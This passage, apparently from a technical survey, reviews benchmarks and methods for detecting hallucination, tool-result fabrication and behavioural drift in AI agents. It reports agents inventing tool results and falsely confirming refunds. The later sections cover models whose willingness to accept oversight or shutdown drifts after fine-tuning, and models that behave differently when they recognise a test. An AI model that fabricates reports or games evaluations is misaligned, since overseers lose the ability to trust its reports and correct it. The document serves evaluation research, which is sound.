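*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sorts hallucinated actions by whether they contradict the agent's instructions, the history of the run, or the latest observation of the environment. The refund agent contradicted its instructions when it tried to refund a 42-day-old order, and its latest observation when it announced a refund after a timeout. An agent that repeated a step it had already completed would contradict its history. The paper defines hallucination narrowly, so clicking a button that isn't on the page counts,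 but choosing the wrong button out of ignorance doesn't.

To build the benchmark, they ran agents in six existing test environments, including τ-bench and SWE-bench, and looked for steps where an agent hallucinated even though it had enough evidence to act correctly. They saved everything the model received at that step as a snapshot. A model under test gets the snapshot and chooses only the next action, so every model faces the same situation. OpenAI's o4-mini helped create more snapshots by varying the saved ones, for example by changing the question that a simulated colleague asks.

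In one snapshot, the agent has to message two colleagues about their passwords. It tried to open the chat with the second colleague, but the click on their name failed, so the window still shows the chat with the first. An agent that assumes the click worked sends the second colleague's password to the first.

The judge, also o4-mini, reads the snapshot and the model's reasoning and action, using a separate prompt for each kind of risk. It identifies the trap, then gives 2 points if the model handled it properly, 1 if the response was unclear and 0 if the model hallucinated. The table gives the range for the 11 models that could process every snapshot.

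| Situation | Example | Share of actions scored 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Unachievable goal | The user asks the agent to fill in a field that doesn't exist | 41–65% |
| Question outside the task | A colleague asks for a fact the agent doesn't have | 32–50% |
| Repetitive history | The agent has already tried the same action several times | 23–59% |
| Unexpected transition | A click fails and the page stays the same | 21–56% |
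| Poor instructions | A detail turns out to be missing or misleading | 20–49% |
| Errors in the history | The environment has reported that an earlier action failed | 19–40% |
| Pop-ups | A survey or advertisement appears | 0–15% |

Overall rates ranged from 29.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 44.2% for Llama 3.1 70B. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are poor estimates of current agents' rates.

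A low hallucination rate doesn't always mean good behaviour. With poor instructions, DeepSeek's reasoning model hallucinated on only 5.3% of the snapshots it could process, compared with 34.8% for GPT-4o. Yet their average scores were almost the same, because most of the DeepSeek model's actions earned the middle score.

The judge, o4-mini, also makes errors. It matched the human score on 75.6% of 160 actions and caught 78.9% of the hallucinations. When Zhang and colleagues reran it at a higher temperature, it repeated its verdict only 82% to 85% of the time. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little.

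### When the right tool is missing

An agent may also invent a tool. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha et al., 2025) tests this with 296 questions, each of which requires one particular tool. In the no-tool task, the model has no tools and might be asked for the current time in a certain village. In the distractor-tool task, it has one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both tasks, the model should admit that it can't answer. An LLM judge flags responses in which the model invents a tool or uses the irrelevant one.

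They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train two versions of Qwen2.5 7B to use tools. Only one version had to write out its reasoning before each tool call.

| Version | No-tool hallucinations | Distractor-tool hallucinations | Reward on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
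| Trained with written reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues link the jump to the reasoning step, since the two training runs were otherwise identical. But the version that reasoned also learned the task much better, and a model that has learned tool calling more thoroughly might call tools more often when none fits. Comparing versions with equal rewards would separate the two explanations. In another experiment, hallucination also rose when they trained the model only on school mathematics problems. Those problems involve no tools, so this rise is harder to explain by how well the model learned to call them.

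The cleanest comparison uses Qwen3 models, whose reasoning mode can be turned on or off. Turning it on raised the hallucination rate in all four tests, but with 296 questions per test, only the rise from 36.2% to 56.8% for the 8B model with a distractor is clearly larger than chance. Even with reasoning on, Qwen3 8B hallucinated on 5.4% of the no-tool questions, far less than the older Qwen2.5 7B did without reasoning. Reasoning may make a given model more prone to inventing tools, but other parts of its training seem to matter more.

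Telling the model not to invent tools helped only slightly. Further training on pairs of good and bad responses helped more, but it made the model worse at its tasks.

### When a tool returns nothing usable

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a tool that never returned a usable value, even when the model retried. The questions were about facts such as an account balance or a product's stock. The researchers counted a response as dishonest if it gave a value that the tool's result didn't support, or refused by citing a rule or limitation that didn't exist. With a typical company prompt, 14.1% of 688 responses were dishonest, but the rate varied greatly with the type of failure.

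| Tool result | Did the tool report an error? | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| Value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | No | 45.3% |
| Corrupted value | No | 23.3% |
| Outdated value | No | 18.6% |
| Required field missing | No | 14.0% |
| Empty result | No | 8.1% |
| Result cut off before the value | No | 3.5% |
| Server error | Yes | 0.0% |
| Timeout | Yes | 0.0% |

Some of the dishonest responses may be fairly harmless. Sethi and colleagues count a reply as a fabrication even if it repeats the placeholder, as in "The current balance is [REDACTED]", which few customers would believe.

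The zero for timeouts doesn't rule out a false confirmation from the refund agent, because these questions all asked for a value. The model would have had to make up a number to answer after a timeout, whereas an agent can confirm a refund just by assuming that its request worked. This experiment didn't test that kind of claim.

The rate of dishonest responses also depended on the prompt, falling to 10.2% with a neutral prompt and rising to 24.7% with the standard prompt of CrewAI, a popular agent framework. None of the nine frameworks that Sethi and colleagues examined gave the model instructions for handling tool failures. When they required the model to begin its answer with a line stating whether retrieval had succeeded or failed, the rate dropped from 14.1% to 0.9%. With CrewAI's prompt, the same addition reduced it from 28.3% to 6.1% on a separate set of questions. But every tool result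 in the benchmark was unusable, so the experiment couldn't test whether the extra line also makes an agent reject good data. A larger Gemini model labeled the responses, and one person had checked its labeling on 30 responses.

Silent failures led to fabrication much more often in *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026), where four models received empty or malformed results marked as successful and 56.6% of their valid responses contained fabrications. In the Gemini experiment, the average for the six silent failures was about 13% under a similarly neutral prompt. The two experiments used different models, tools and labelling rules, so neither figure is a general rate for silent failures. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) also identifies disturbed tool output as the main weak point of the seven models it tested, ahead of changes to the tool's description, the user's request or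 the runtime environment.

### Reporting results without calling a tool

Fabrication is much rarer when tools work. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) gave 19 models 750 questions that required a tool. The tools returned values that differed from what a model was likely to remember. Depending on the model, 0.1% to 2.4% of responses added invented details to the tool's result. Models far more often failed to call the tool at all (12% to 29%).

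These figures leave out one kind of fabrication. Two further models, GLM-4 9B and Mistral 7B, made no valid tool calls, but some of their answers cited a tool by name and gave plausible values. Soni counts such answers as skipped calls.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) measured how often 13 agents reported a tool result without having received one. The rate ranged from zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 7B to 38.5% of runs for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes 3 8B.

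The harness caused much of the problem. It let a model write a tool request and a final answer in the same message, but the harness ended the run when it found a final answer, without executing the request. The proprietary models completed no tool call in 469 runs, and in 462 of those they had written a request and a final answer together. Qwen2.5 14B called tools in 61% of runs with this harness but in 93.5% with the standard function-calling interface. A team that sees more fabricated results after an update should therefore check the harness before blaming the model.

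### One false value, carried forward

Gurram also tested how far a single error spreads. After the agent had written its first tool call, the harness replaced one argument with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester for London. The agent then received the weather for Manchester and carried on. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with and without the change, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Where the altered call ran without errors, it rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. It was rare for an agent to notice the mismatch and repeat the call.

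Two of the seven models seemed almost unaffected by the alterations, but not because they handled them well. One of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, executed no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, so there was usually nothing to corrupt. A benchmark that measured only the damage from bad tool calls would rate it as robust.

An agent may repeat false data because it has no reason to doubt it. For example, a booking tool may report success without changing the booking. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,191 τ-bench runs with faults of this kind. In 44 of the runs where the agent relied on the false information, evidence against it appeared, but in only 17 of these did it appear before the agent first used the information. In the other 27, it appeared afterwards. Counting all 44 as ignored evidence would overstate that failure by a factor of more than two.

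### Fixes that work for only one set of tools

Some researchers have trained or adjusted models to choose tools more reliably. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that these fixes can fail when the tools change. They call it "hallucination escape" when a fix reduces errors with the tools it was tuned on but increases errors with other versions of the same tools.

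One study tested five fixes for hallucination on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. The correct tool was always available, but in five altered versions of the toolset, its name, description or arguments changed, or similar but unsuitable tools appeared beside it. The fixes lowered the hallucination rate by an average of 8.0 points with the original tools, but raised it by an average of about 2.7 points with the altered versions. Averaged over all six versions, the models hallucinated slightly more with the fixes than without them.

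Even without any fix, replacing a tool with an equivalent one under another name raised Llama's rate of wrong tool choices from 22.7% to 50.4%. For four recent, stronger models, the rate rose from 3.9–8.6% to 19.6–31.4%. The models seem to be biased towards particular tools. When Qi and colleagues removed the tool list and sampled each answer ten times, models named the same tool in 61% to 78% of samples on average, and they made more errors when the actual tool had a different name.

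The paper's own method, EscapeGuard, detects such a conflict in the model's internal activity and increases the model's attention to the current tool definitions. For Llama, it reduced the average rate across the six versions from 41.4% to 17.2%. The comparison favours EscapeGuard because its detector was trained on examples with renamed tools, while the five earlier fixes were not. EscapeGuard requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a model from a provider don't have. The tests covered only single calls. In a full agent loop, a call to a tool that no longer exists would return an error, and the model might then choose correctly.

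### Finding the faulty step

*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can find the step where an agent went wrong. The paper defines this as the earliest step whose correction would have led to the right result. In the refund transcript, it would be the refund call rather than the false reply, because an agent that had applied the 30-day rule would have declined the refund and had no timeout to misreport.

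The researchers ran seven agent frameworks, mostly with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on questions about general knowledge, science, mathematics, everyday assistance and tool use. They removed runs that ended without an answer and those with only one or two steps. Four models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3 32B) then judged the remaining transcripts, and those on which all four agreed were discarded. This left 693 transcripts, 443 of which contained hallucinations, defined as any error that leads to a wrong final answer, including a mistake in arithmetic.

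Gemini 2.5 Pro found the faulty step most often, in 41.1% of the hallucinated transcripts, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. GPT-5 was better at deciding whether a transcript contained a hallucination, but it located only 32.7% of the faulty steps. Results depended even more on the kind of error than on the model.

| Kind of error | Example | Steps found, average of five proprietary models |
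|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | A wrong inference or calculation | 54.9% |
| Human interaction | A false message from the user | 47.9% |
| Retrieval | A badly worded search or an inaccurate summary | 34.6% |
| Planning | A plan based on a made-up fact | 26.9% |
| Tool use | A missing call, an unnecessary call or a wrong argument | 11.6% |

GPT-5 found only 4.9% of tool-use errors, fewer than the 7.2% that random guessing would find. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on these errors, finding 19.4%. Liu and colleagues suggest that tool errors are hard to locate because the judge must track the environment's state, while a reasoning error is visible in the text.

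As with FaithBench, selecting cases on which models disagree lowers all of these scores. Suppose each of four judges finds the right step in 70% of all transcripts, and all four are right on the same 45%. After those transcripts are removed, each judge is right on only (70 − 45) / (100 − 45) ≈ 45% of the rest. The four models that did the filtering were also among the 13 tested. Each hallucinated transcript remained only if at least one of the four got it wrong, so their average on those transcripts couldn't exceed 75% if they repeated their earlier answers.

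The filter doesn't fully explain the low scores, because Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash weren't used in it and still found only 33% to 36% of the faulty steps. They may, however, share weaknesses with the models that were used. People also found the task hard, and initially agreed on the faulty step in 77.9% of cases. The annotators worked from suggestions based on reasoning by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may have biased the labels in favour of those two models.

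Showing GPT-5 the transcript one step at a time raised its score from 32.7% to 42.7%, but used more than three times as many tokens. The extra tokens may be worthwhile for a few important failures. Long transcripts remain difficult. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5 scored 40.3% on transcripts with up to five steps and 23.9% on those with eleven or more.

### Checking claims against the tool log

Because models are so poor at locating tool errors, it makes sense to use code for some of the checking. For example, code could check that every confirmed refund has a successful refund call for the same order and amount. The refund reply would fail this check.

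The 60-day policy is harder because no tool returned it. A rule could flag every number that doesn't appear in a tool result, but it would flag the correct 30 days too unless the policy was part of the comparison. Gurram tried a number rule of this kind with GPT-4o-mini. It blocked 62 answers and did worse than blocking answers at random, partly because it mistook list numbering and parts of dates for claims. (The labels for this test came from crude text matching.)

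Gurram's main checker is more thorough: it checks that the agent called the right tools with the right arguments, that the final state is correct, and that each value in the answer comes from the correct tool result. On the 1,085 pairs with and without a wrong argument, it measured a 22.0-point rise in errors, while a panel of three LLM judges measured a 2.5-point rise.

Much of that gap comes from the evidence each grader had. The judges compared the answer with a short description of the task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", and could not know what temperature the tool had returned. The comparison therefore shows that the log is useful more than it shows that code grades better than language models.

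Advani's test was fairer because the judges could read the whole transcript. Five judges with five different prompts had to distinguish false claims of success from real ones in tau2-bench. None had an AUROC above 0.65, where 0.5 is chance, even with the full task specification. Confident closing language made them more likely to accept a transcript, whether or not the agent had succeeded. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. But it relied on wording typical of failed runs, so an update that changed the agent's style could make it less accurate.

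A log check might not solve this problem. If the agent changes the wrong booking and every call succeeds, its claim to have changed a booking matches the log. Finding the error would require comparing the final database with the customer's request.

Code also has to recognise a claim before it can check it. The reply "You'll see the $84 on your card soon" confirms a refund without using the word "refund". Gurram's rules for spotting fabricated results were rarely wrong when they flagged something, but they missed about a third of the cases that an LLM judge found. Exact matching can also be too strict. In Soni's benchmark, two LLM judges jointly overruled the rule-based label 8.4% of the time, often because a model had reported the right value in different words. A team could have a language model list the claims in a reply, then use code to look up each one in the log.

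This only works if the log is trustworthy. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), Basu has the harness sign a record of each tool call with a key the model doesn't have, so the model can't forge one. Comparing replies with these receipts caught 94.2% of references to invented tool calls, 91.3% of false claims that something was absent and 87.6% of wrong counts, and took less than 15 milliseconds per response. A receipt for the refund call would record the timeout, but it couldn't show whether the refund had gone through anyway.

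### From constructed situations to ordinary use

The overall rate of hallucination in ordinary use depends on how often each risky situation occurs:

overall rate = sum over situations of (how often it occurs × hallucination rate when it occurs).

Constructed tests estimate how often an agent hallucinates in a given situation, but not how often that situation arises. The 14.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, gives equal weight to eight kinds of tool failure. If 95% of a shop's failures were timeouts and server errors and 5% were redacted values, for which the rate was 45.3%, the same test results would give 0.05 × 45.3% = 2.3%. In a second shop, where half the failures were redacted values and the rest were timeouts and server errors, they would give 23%. If tools failed in one conversation out of 100, the overall rate from this cause would be 0.02% in the first shop and 0.2% in the second.

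How researchers select cases can also inflate the second factor. Zhang and colleagues took their snapshots from moments where an agent had already hallucinated, which are probably harder than the average missing field or failed click. A snapshot also covers only one action, so it doesn't show whether the agent would notice its mistake a step later or build on it and do more damage.

Using simulated tools may affect hallucination rates less than the choice of situations does. Gurram had four OpenAI models attempt the same 80 tasks with simulated and with real tools. The models fabricated results in 13.8% of the simulated runs and 11.6% of the real ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tasks involved web searches, calculations and reading files, so the result may not carry over to payments or bookings.

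Constructed tests are better suited to comparing two versions of an agent. If the new version confirms a refund after 20% of simulated timeouts and the old one after 5%, the new version handles timeouts worse, however rare they are. To estimate how many customers this would affect, the shop needs to count the timeouts in its own logs.

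## Repeated runs and deliberately induced changes

To tell whether an update has made an agent worse, a team needs to know how much the agent's results vary when nothing has changed, and how large a change must be for its test to detect it. Researchers measure the variation by running the same agent many times. To learn what a test can detect, they change an agent on purpose and check whether the test detects the change.

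### Four kinds of reliability

An agent that passes 80% of its trials may fail the same tasks every time or different ones on each run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measures such differences with twelve metrics in four groups, which it takes from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Group | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
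| Consistency | Outcome | Average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often they use each kind of action |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the edits needed to turn one run's actions into another's, divided by the length of the longer run |
| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average relative variation in cost, time and calls |
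| Robustness | Tool faults, altered formats, reworded prompts (three metrics) | Accuracy under the change divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Chance that a success got a higher confidence than a failure |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 or 0 |
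| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the violations |

Suppose the refund agent looks up the order, checks the policy and issues the refund in one run, but checks the policy first in another. The two runs use the same actions equally often, so they score 1 for their mix of actions. Turning one three-step sequence into the other takes two edits, so they score only 0.33 (1 − 2/3) for the sequence of actions.

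The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Safety stays separate because an average could hide disastrous behavior that occurs only 1% of the time in an agent that behaves well the other 99%.

The researchers tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The tasks were 165 general-assistant problems from the GAIA benchmark and 26 of the 50 airline requests in τ-bench. An outside audit had found errors in the other 24. Each model attempted every task five times, with the temperature at zero where the provider allowed it. Further runs used five paraphrases of each task, faults injected with a probability of 20%, and changed field names and date formats. The agents rated their own confidence after finishing, and an LLM judge looked for rule violations.

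Over 24 months of model releases, reliability rose much less than accuracy, improving moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Tool faults and altered formats hurt most models only a little, while rewording the task hurt some models much more than others. Confidence ratings became better calibrated. But on GAIA, recent models' ratings were no better than older models' at separating failed tasks from successful ones, and some were worse. Rule violations became rarer, and the most common kind was a wrong charge or refund.

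The paper describes its metrics as independent of accuracy, but the formulas don't fully support this. An agent that fails a task every time gets a perfect outcome consistency of 1. If an update lets it pass four times out of five, the score falls to (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. This effect could account for some of the gap between accuracy and reliability, and for the finding that small models are often at least as consistent as large ones. The Brier score can instead rise with accuracy. An agent that always states its average success rate as its confidence scores 0.75 when it is right half the time and 0.91 when it is right 90% of the time, though in both cases it can't tell its good answers from its bad ones. A team that tracks these metrics should therefore look at them alongside the pass rate.

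### Sixteen correct answers in a row

Pass^k doesn't reward consistent failure, because an agent that always fails scores 0. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied pass^k to 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. Eighteen models answered each question six times, without tools.

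The strictest score, family pass^4, estimates the probability that a model gets 16 answers right in a row, four for each of the four questions in a family. It is the product of the four questions' pass^4 scores. If a model gets one of its six answers to a question wrong, its pass^4 for that question falls to 1/3. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged 86% on family pass^4.

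| Model | Single try | Family pass^4 | Expected if errors were spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 1% |

The last column is the single-try score raised to the 16th power. The measured scores are much higher because each model's errors cluster on certain questions. On average, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

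Failing one question was a weak predictor of failing the other three in the family. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had errors on just one question. A regression suite with only one version of each task could therefore miss failures on near-copies of that task.

Whether an evaluation detects a change in reasoning effort can depend on the metric. When Kelly and colleagues lowered Claude Sonnet 5.5 from its highest reasoning effort to low, its family pass^4 fell from 67.6% to 35.3%, but its chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts stayed close to 100%.

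These percentages don't describe ordinary use, because the benchmark includes only questions that at least one of several earlier models got wrong, and none of them involve tools or long tasks. People answered 90.8% of the first questions in each family correctly, but nobody measured how consistent people are across 16 answers.

An LLM judge graded the answers against a reference, and a second model reviewed the ones it failed. About 3% of the failed answers, or 0.3% of all answers, seemed correct or defensible. A judge that wrongly failed 0.3% of answers at random would fail about 5% of flawless families of 16 answers. The review covered only failed answers, so it couldn't find wrong answers that the judge had accepted.

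### Rewording the task or changing its surroundings

In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) tested whether a change that shouldn't matter alters what an agent does. They used benchmarks for fixing software, transforming data and calling functions. In some runs they paraphrased the instructions, translated them into another language and back, or added irrelevant text. In others they changed the environment by renaming variables, reordering database columns or adding decoy functions. They also moved the description of a software bug into a simulated issue tracker, which the agent had to query.

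Their test compares the sequence of actions in ordinary runs with the sequence in altered runs. If s is the average similarity between two runs, the distance is

s(ordinary, ordinary) + s(altered, altered) − 2 × s(ordinary, altered).

If all three similarities are 0.8, the distance is zero, so the change has had no more effect than running the task again. If the similarity between ordinary and altered runs is 0.5 and the other two are still 0.8, the distance is 0.6. The first term requires at least two ordinary runs of each task, because a single run can't show how much the agent normally varies.

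Raj and colleagues report that agents which coped well with reworded instructions were often brittle when the environment changed, and that this was easier to see in action sequences than in success rates. This seems to contradict the finding that rewording hurts some models while altered formats do little harm, perhaps because the two studies made different changes. A renamed field leaves the task much as it was, whereas a bug report hidden in an issue tracker requires extra steps. Even an agent that handles the tracker perfectly has to act differently, so part of the measured inconsistency may be unavoidable. For the refund agent, a team could avoid this problem by comparing the final state of the database and using the action sequences only to look for causes.

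### How AgentAssay decides

Bhardwaj designed AgentAssay to detect regressions in agents whose results vary between runs. It can compare a 95% confidence interval for an agent's pass rate with a required minimum. The verdict is "pass" if the whole interval is at or above the minimum, "fail" if it is entirely below, and "inconclusive" otherwise. Suppose the minimum is 85% and the agent passes 90% of its trials. After 50 trials the interval runs from 79% to 96%, and after 100 from 83% to 94%, so both verdicts are inconclusive. After 200 trials the lower end reaches 85.1%, so the verdict is "pass".

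When comparing two versions, AgentAssay reports a failure only if the drop is statistically significant and at least as large as a minimum the team chose. It reports a pass only if the drop isn't significant and the test had enough trials to detect a real drop. Any other result is inconclusive, and a person decides whether to release the update.

Requiring a minimum drop weakens the test more than the paper acknowledges. If the true drop equals the minimum, the observed drop will fall short of it about half the time, so the tool will report a failure in only about half of tests, however many trials it runs. This contradicts the paper's proof, under which the test would have its full planned power. With enough trials, most of the missed cases would be reported as inconclusive rather than as passes, so someone would still look at them.

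AgentAssay can also stop early by using Wald's sequential test, with a cap on the number of trials.

Its most unusual feature is the behavioural fingerprint, a list of 14 numbers that describes a run. They cover which tools the agent used, how many steps it took, how long its answer was, whether it recovered from errors and what the run cost. A statistical test called Hotelling's T² compares the average fingerprints of two versions of the agent, taking into account how much each number normally varies and how the numbers move together. If the refund agent began looking up every order three times but still gave the right answer, its fingerprint would change even though its pass rate stayed the same.

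### What AgentAssay's experiments measured

Bhardwaj ran 7,605 trials with five models on shopping, customer support and programming tasks. The main comparison used four of the models. In the table, "detection" is the share of checks that reported a change in behaviour.

| Method | Trials per check | Cost saved | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of trials | 100 | – | 0% |
| Sequential test | 22 | 77.6% | 0% |
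| Sequential test with fingerprints | 20.3 | 79.5% | 86% |
| The same, with the number of trials adjusted to the agent's variability | 20.3 | 79.7% | 86% |
| Stored transcripts, no new runs | 0 | 100% | 94% |

The pass rate stayed at 100% throughout, so the first two methods had no drop to detect, and their 0% detection rates aren't evidence that pass-or-fail testing is weak. The paper also doesn't describe any deliberate change that the fingerprints were supposed to catch. Without such a change or a null test, the fingerprints' 86% detection rate could include many false alarms. The text also gives different figures in places, such as 79% instead of 86%.

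The savings from sequential testing mostly reflect the test's settings, because every test stopped after exactly 22 trials, as it would if every trial passed. An agent that sometimes fails needs more trials. To distinguish a 90% pass rate from 80%, with 5% false alarms and 10% misses, Wald's formulas give an average of about 54 trials, which saves roughly half the trials. The 100% saving comes from reusing old transcripts, which a new version doesn't have. The paper states that checking a new version for regressions requires new runs.

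The tasks were also small. GPT-5.2 used an average of 112 tokens per trial, which cost less than a tenth of a cent.

AgentAssay includes tools for a better experiment, adapted from mutation testing of ordinary software. They deliberately damage the agent by deleting an instruction, removing a tool, swapping the model or cutting off part of the input. A good suite for the refund agent should fail a version whose prompt is missing the 30-day rule, but pass one in which a word has been replaced with a harmless synonym. Bhardwaj says experiments with injected regressions are still in preparation.

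### A null test and known doses

Kaplan's October 2026 study includes both a null test and deliberate changes of known size. It measures drift in a model's dispositions, such as its willingness to be shut down or to comply with harmful requests, rather than hallucination. The method could also apply to other behaviour.

Kaplan tested two open models, Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The test included 30 questions about self-interest, meaning whether the model seeks more resources or access than its task needs, and 30 about whether it accepts human oversight. Each question had six paraphrases. Another 35 questions were harmful requests. A larger Llama model classified the replies.

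For the null test, each version of a model answered everything twice. On self-interest, the differences between the two samples averaged 0.6 percentage points, and a typical difference was about 3 points. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero for two of the 40 versions, the number expected by chance. A 3-point shift in a single comparison would therefore be weak evidence of drift.

To separate the judge's noise from the model's, Kaplan had the judge label 600 replies again, and it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. In comparisons between versions on self-interest, the judge accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability, and the models' randomness accounted for most of the rest. Asking more questions would therefore improve precision more than using a more consistent judge. But relabelling can't reveal mistakes that the judge makes both times.

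The known doses came from fine-tuning (further training) each version on answers to the same 6,000 medical questions, with the share of subtly harmful answers ranging from 0% to 100%. Kaplan compared the results with those of a version trained only on correct answers, since fine-tuning can change a model even when the data is harmless. On Llama, fine-tuning on correct medical advice alone reduced refusals of harmful requests by 19 points.

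A team that can't fine-tune its model could instead delete the 30-day rule from the refund agent's prompt in 5% of trials, then in 10% and 20%, and see at which percentage its regression test detects the change.

### Reasoning hid the drift

Qwen can reason step by step before it answers, and operators can turn this off. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of acceptable answers on self-interest.

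| Harmful share of training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama (no reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

When the model's reasoning was on, the test found no clear drift until 90% of the training data was harmful, but with reasoning off, its score had already dropped by 30 points at 75%. Readings of the model's internal activity also moved steadily as the share of harmful data increased. These readings alone were a poor measure of harm, because training on correct advice moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as the harmful content then moved it.

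Even brief reasoning hid most of the drift. With 75% harmful data, the measured drift was 21 points without reasoning and 5 points with at most 256 tokens of it. Replacing the reasoning with repeated dots also seemed to hide some of the drift, though this result is uncertain. Kaplan suggests that the training, which contained no written reasoning, mainly changed the model's direct answers, or that reasoning allows the original safety training to influence the answer again. Reasoning also moves all versions' scores towards the top of the scale, where differences are harder to see, but this effect is too small to explain a 30-point gap.

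The 90% threshold is approximate. No dose between 75% and 90% was tested, and the versions with reasoning on ran on different servers, which alone could shift results by up to 3 points. The main experiment discarded and retried any attempt in which Qwen ran out of tokens before answering. A separate experiment instead cut long reasoning short and found a drift of about 4 points at 75%, even with 4,096 tokens of reasoning.

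The study's broader limits are substantial. It has one author and tested two small models, mostly with one training run per dose. It covers chat replies rather than agents with tools, and it didn't test a provider's own updates. Testing with reasoning both on and off still seems sound advice, because it costs little and many operators shorten reasoning to save money.

The choice of questions also mattered. In a preliminary run on seven kinds of behaviour, training on only harmful advice lowered the overall score by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but it lowered the score for self-interest by about 18 points.

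### Do a judge's errors cancel?

Kaplan argues that a judge doesn't have to be more capable than the model it grades if the judge's biases cancel between versions. The null test is supposed to demonstrate this cancellation, since two samples of the same model showed no difference despite any mistakes the classifier made.

That demonstration covers only the case where nothing has changed. Two samples from one model contain the same kinds of replies, so the judge is bound to make the same kinds of mistakes on both. An update may change the replies, and a null test can't show whether the judge handles the new ones equally well.

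Kaplan's own data contain examples of errors that don't cancel. In a check, the classifier of medical advice recognised every correct answer but only 77% of the harmful ones. With reasoning off, the share of Qwen's answers it labelled harmful rose from 0% to 54% between the lowest and highest doses. If the classifier also missed 23% of the harmful answers here, the true rise was about 70 points, so it got the direction of the change right but understated its size.

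The direction of a small change can be uncertain. With reasoning off, Qwen scored 5 points better on self-interest after training on correct advice according to the classifier, but slightly worse according to a second judge, which rated replies from 1 to 7. The classifier had trouble with replies that misunderstood the question and took no position. When Kaplan excluded those replies, the 5-point gain was no longer statistically significant.

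It is therefore reasonable to assume that the judge's errors cancel out between versions when the change is large and in a kind of behaviour the judge handles well. The assumption is riskier when the change is small or when an update alters how the agent writes. It can be tested with human labels for both versions, or with errors planted in replies from both.

### When the model recognises the test

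A better judge doesn't help if the agent behaves differently during tests. Suppose two versions of the refund agent both invent refunds after 10% of timeouts in real use, but never do so when they recognise a test. If the old version recognises 20% of test conversations and the new one 60%, the measured rate falls from 8% to 4%, while the rate for customers stays at 10%.

This behaviour is possible in principle. Kaplan cites Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during tests as it did with real users.

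Two LLM judges rated how much Kaplan's questions resembled a test, giving them an average of 6 out of 7. The self-interest questions that looked most like tests drifted no less than the others. But this is weak evidence that resembling a test doesn't affect drift, because nearly all the questions looked artificial and there were no real user questions to compare them with.

Kaplan also counted how often Qwen's written reasoning mentioned being tested. The unmodified model's reasoning did so on 11% to 15% of questions. The figure rose to 75% when the prompt contained 100 examples of harmful medical advice, yet the model's answers on self-interest barely changed. This suggests that mentioning a test doesn't necessarily alter a model's behaviour, but a model could also recognise a test without mentioning it.

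Kaplan suggests drawing questions unpredictably from real use and reading the model's internal activity, but didn't test whether either would expose a model that deliberately hides drift. For the refund agent, real conversations with the customers' details removed would be harder to recognise as tests than invented ones. The simulated tools would have to be just as convincing, since an order database with only three customers could show the agent that it is being tested.

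## Monitoring deployed models and agents

An agent that passes every test can still get worse if the provider later changes the model. To detect this, the team or an outside group can send the live service the same prompts at regular intervals and compare the answers. The team can also grade a sample of real conversations. This covers what customers ask, but their requests vary from week to week, which makes the grades harder to compare over time.

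### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

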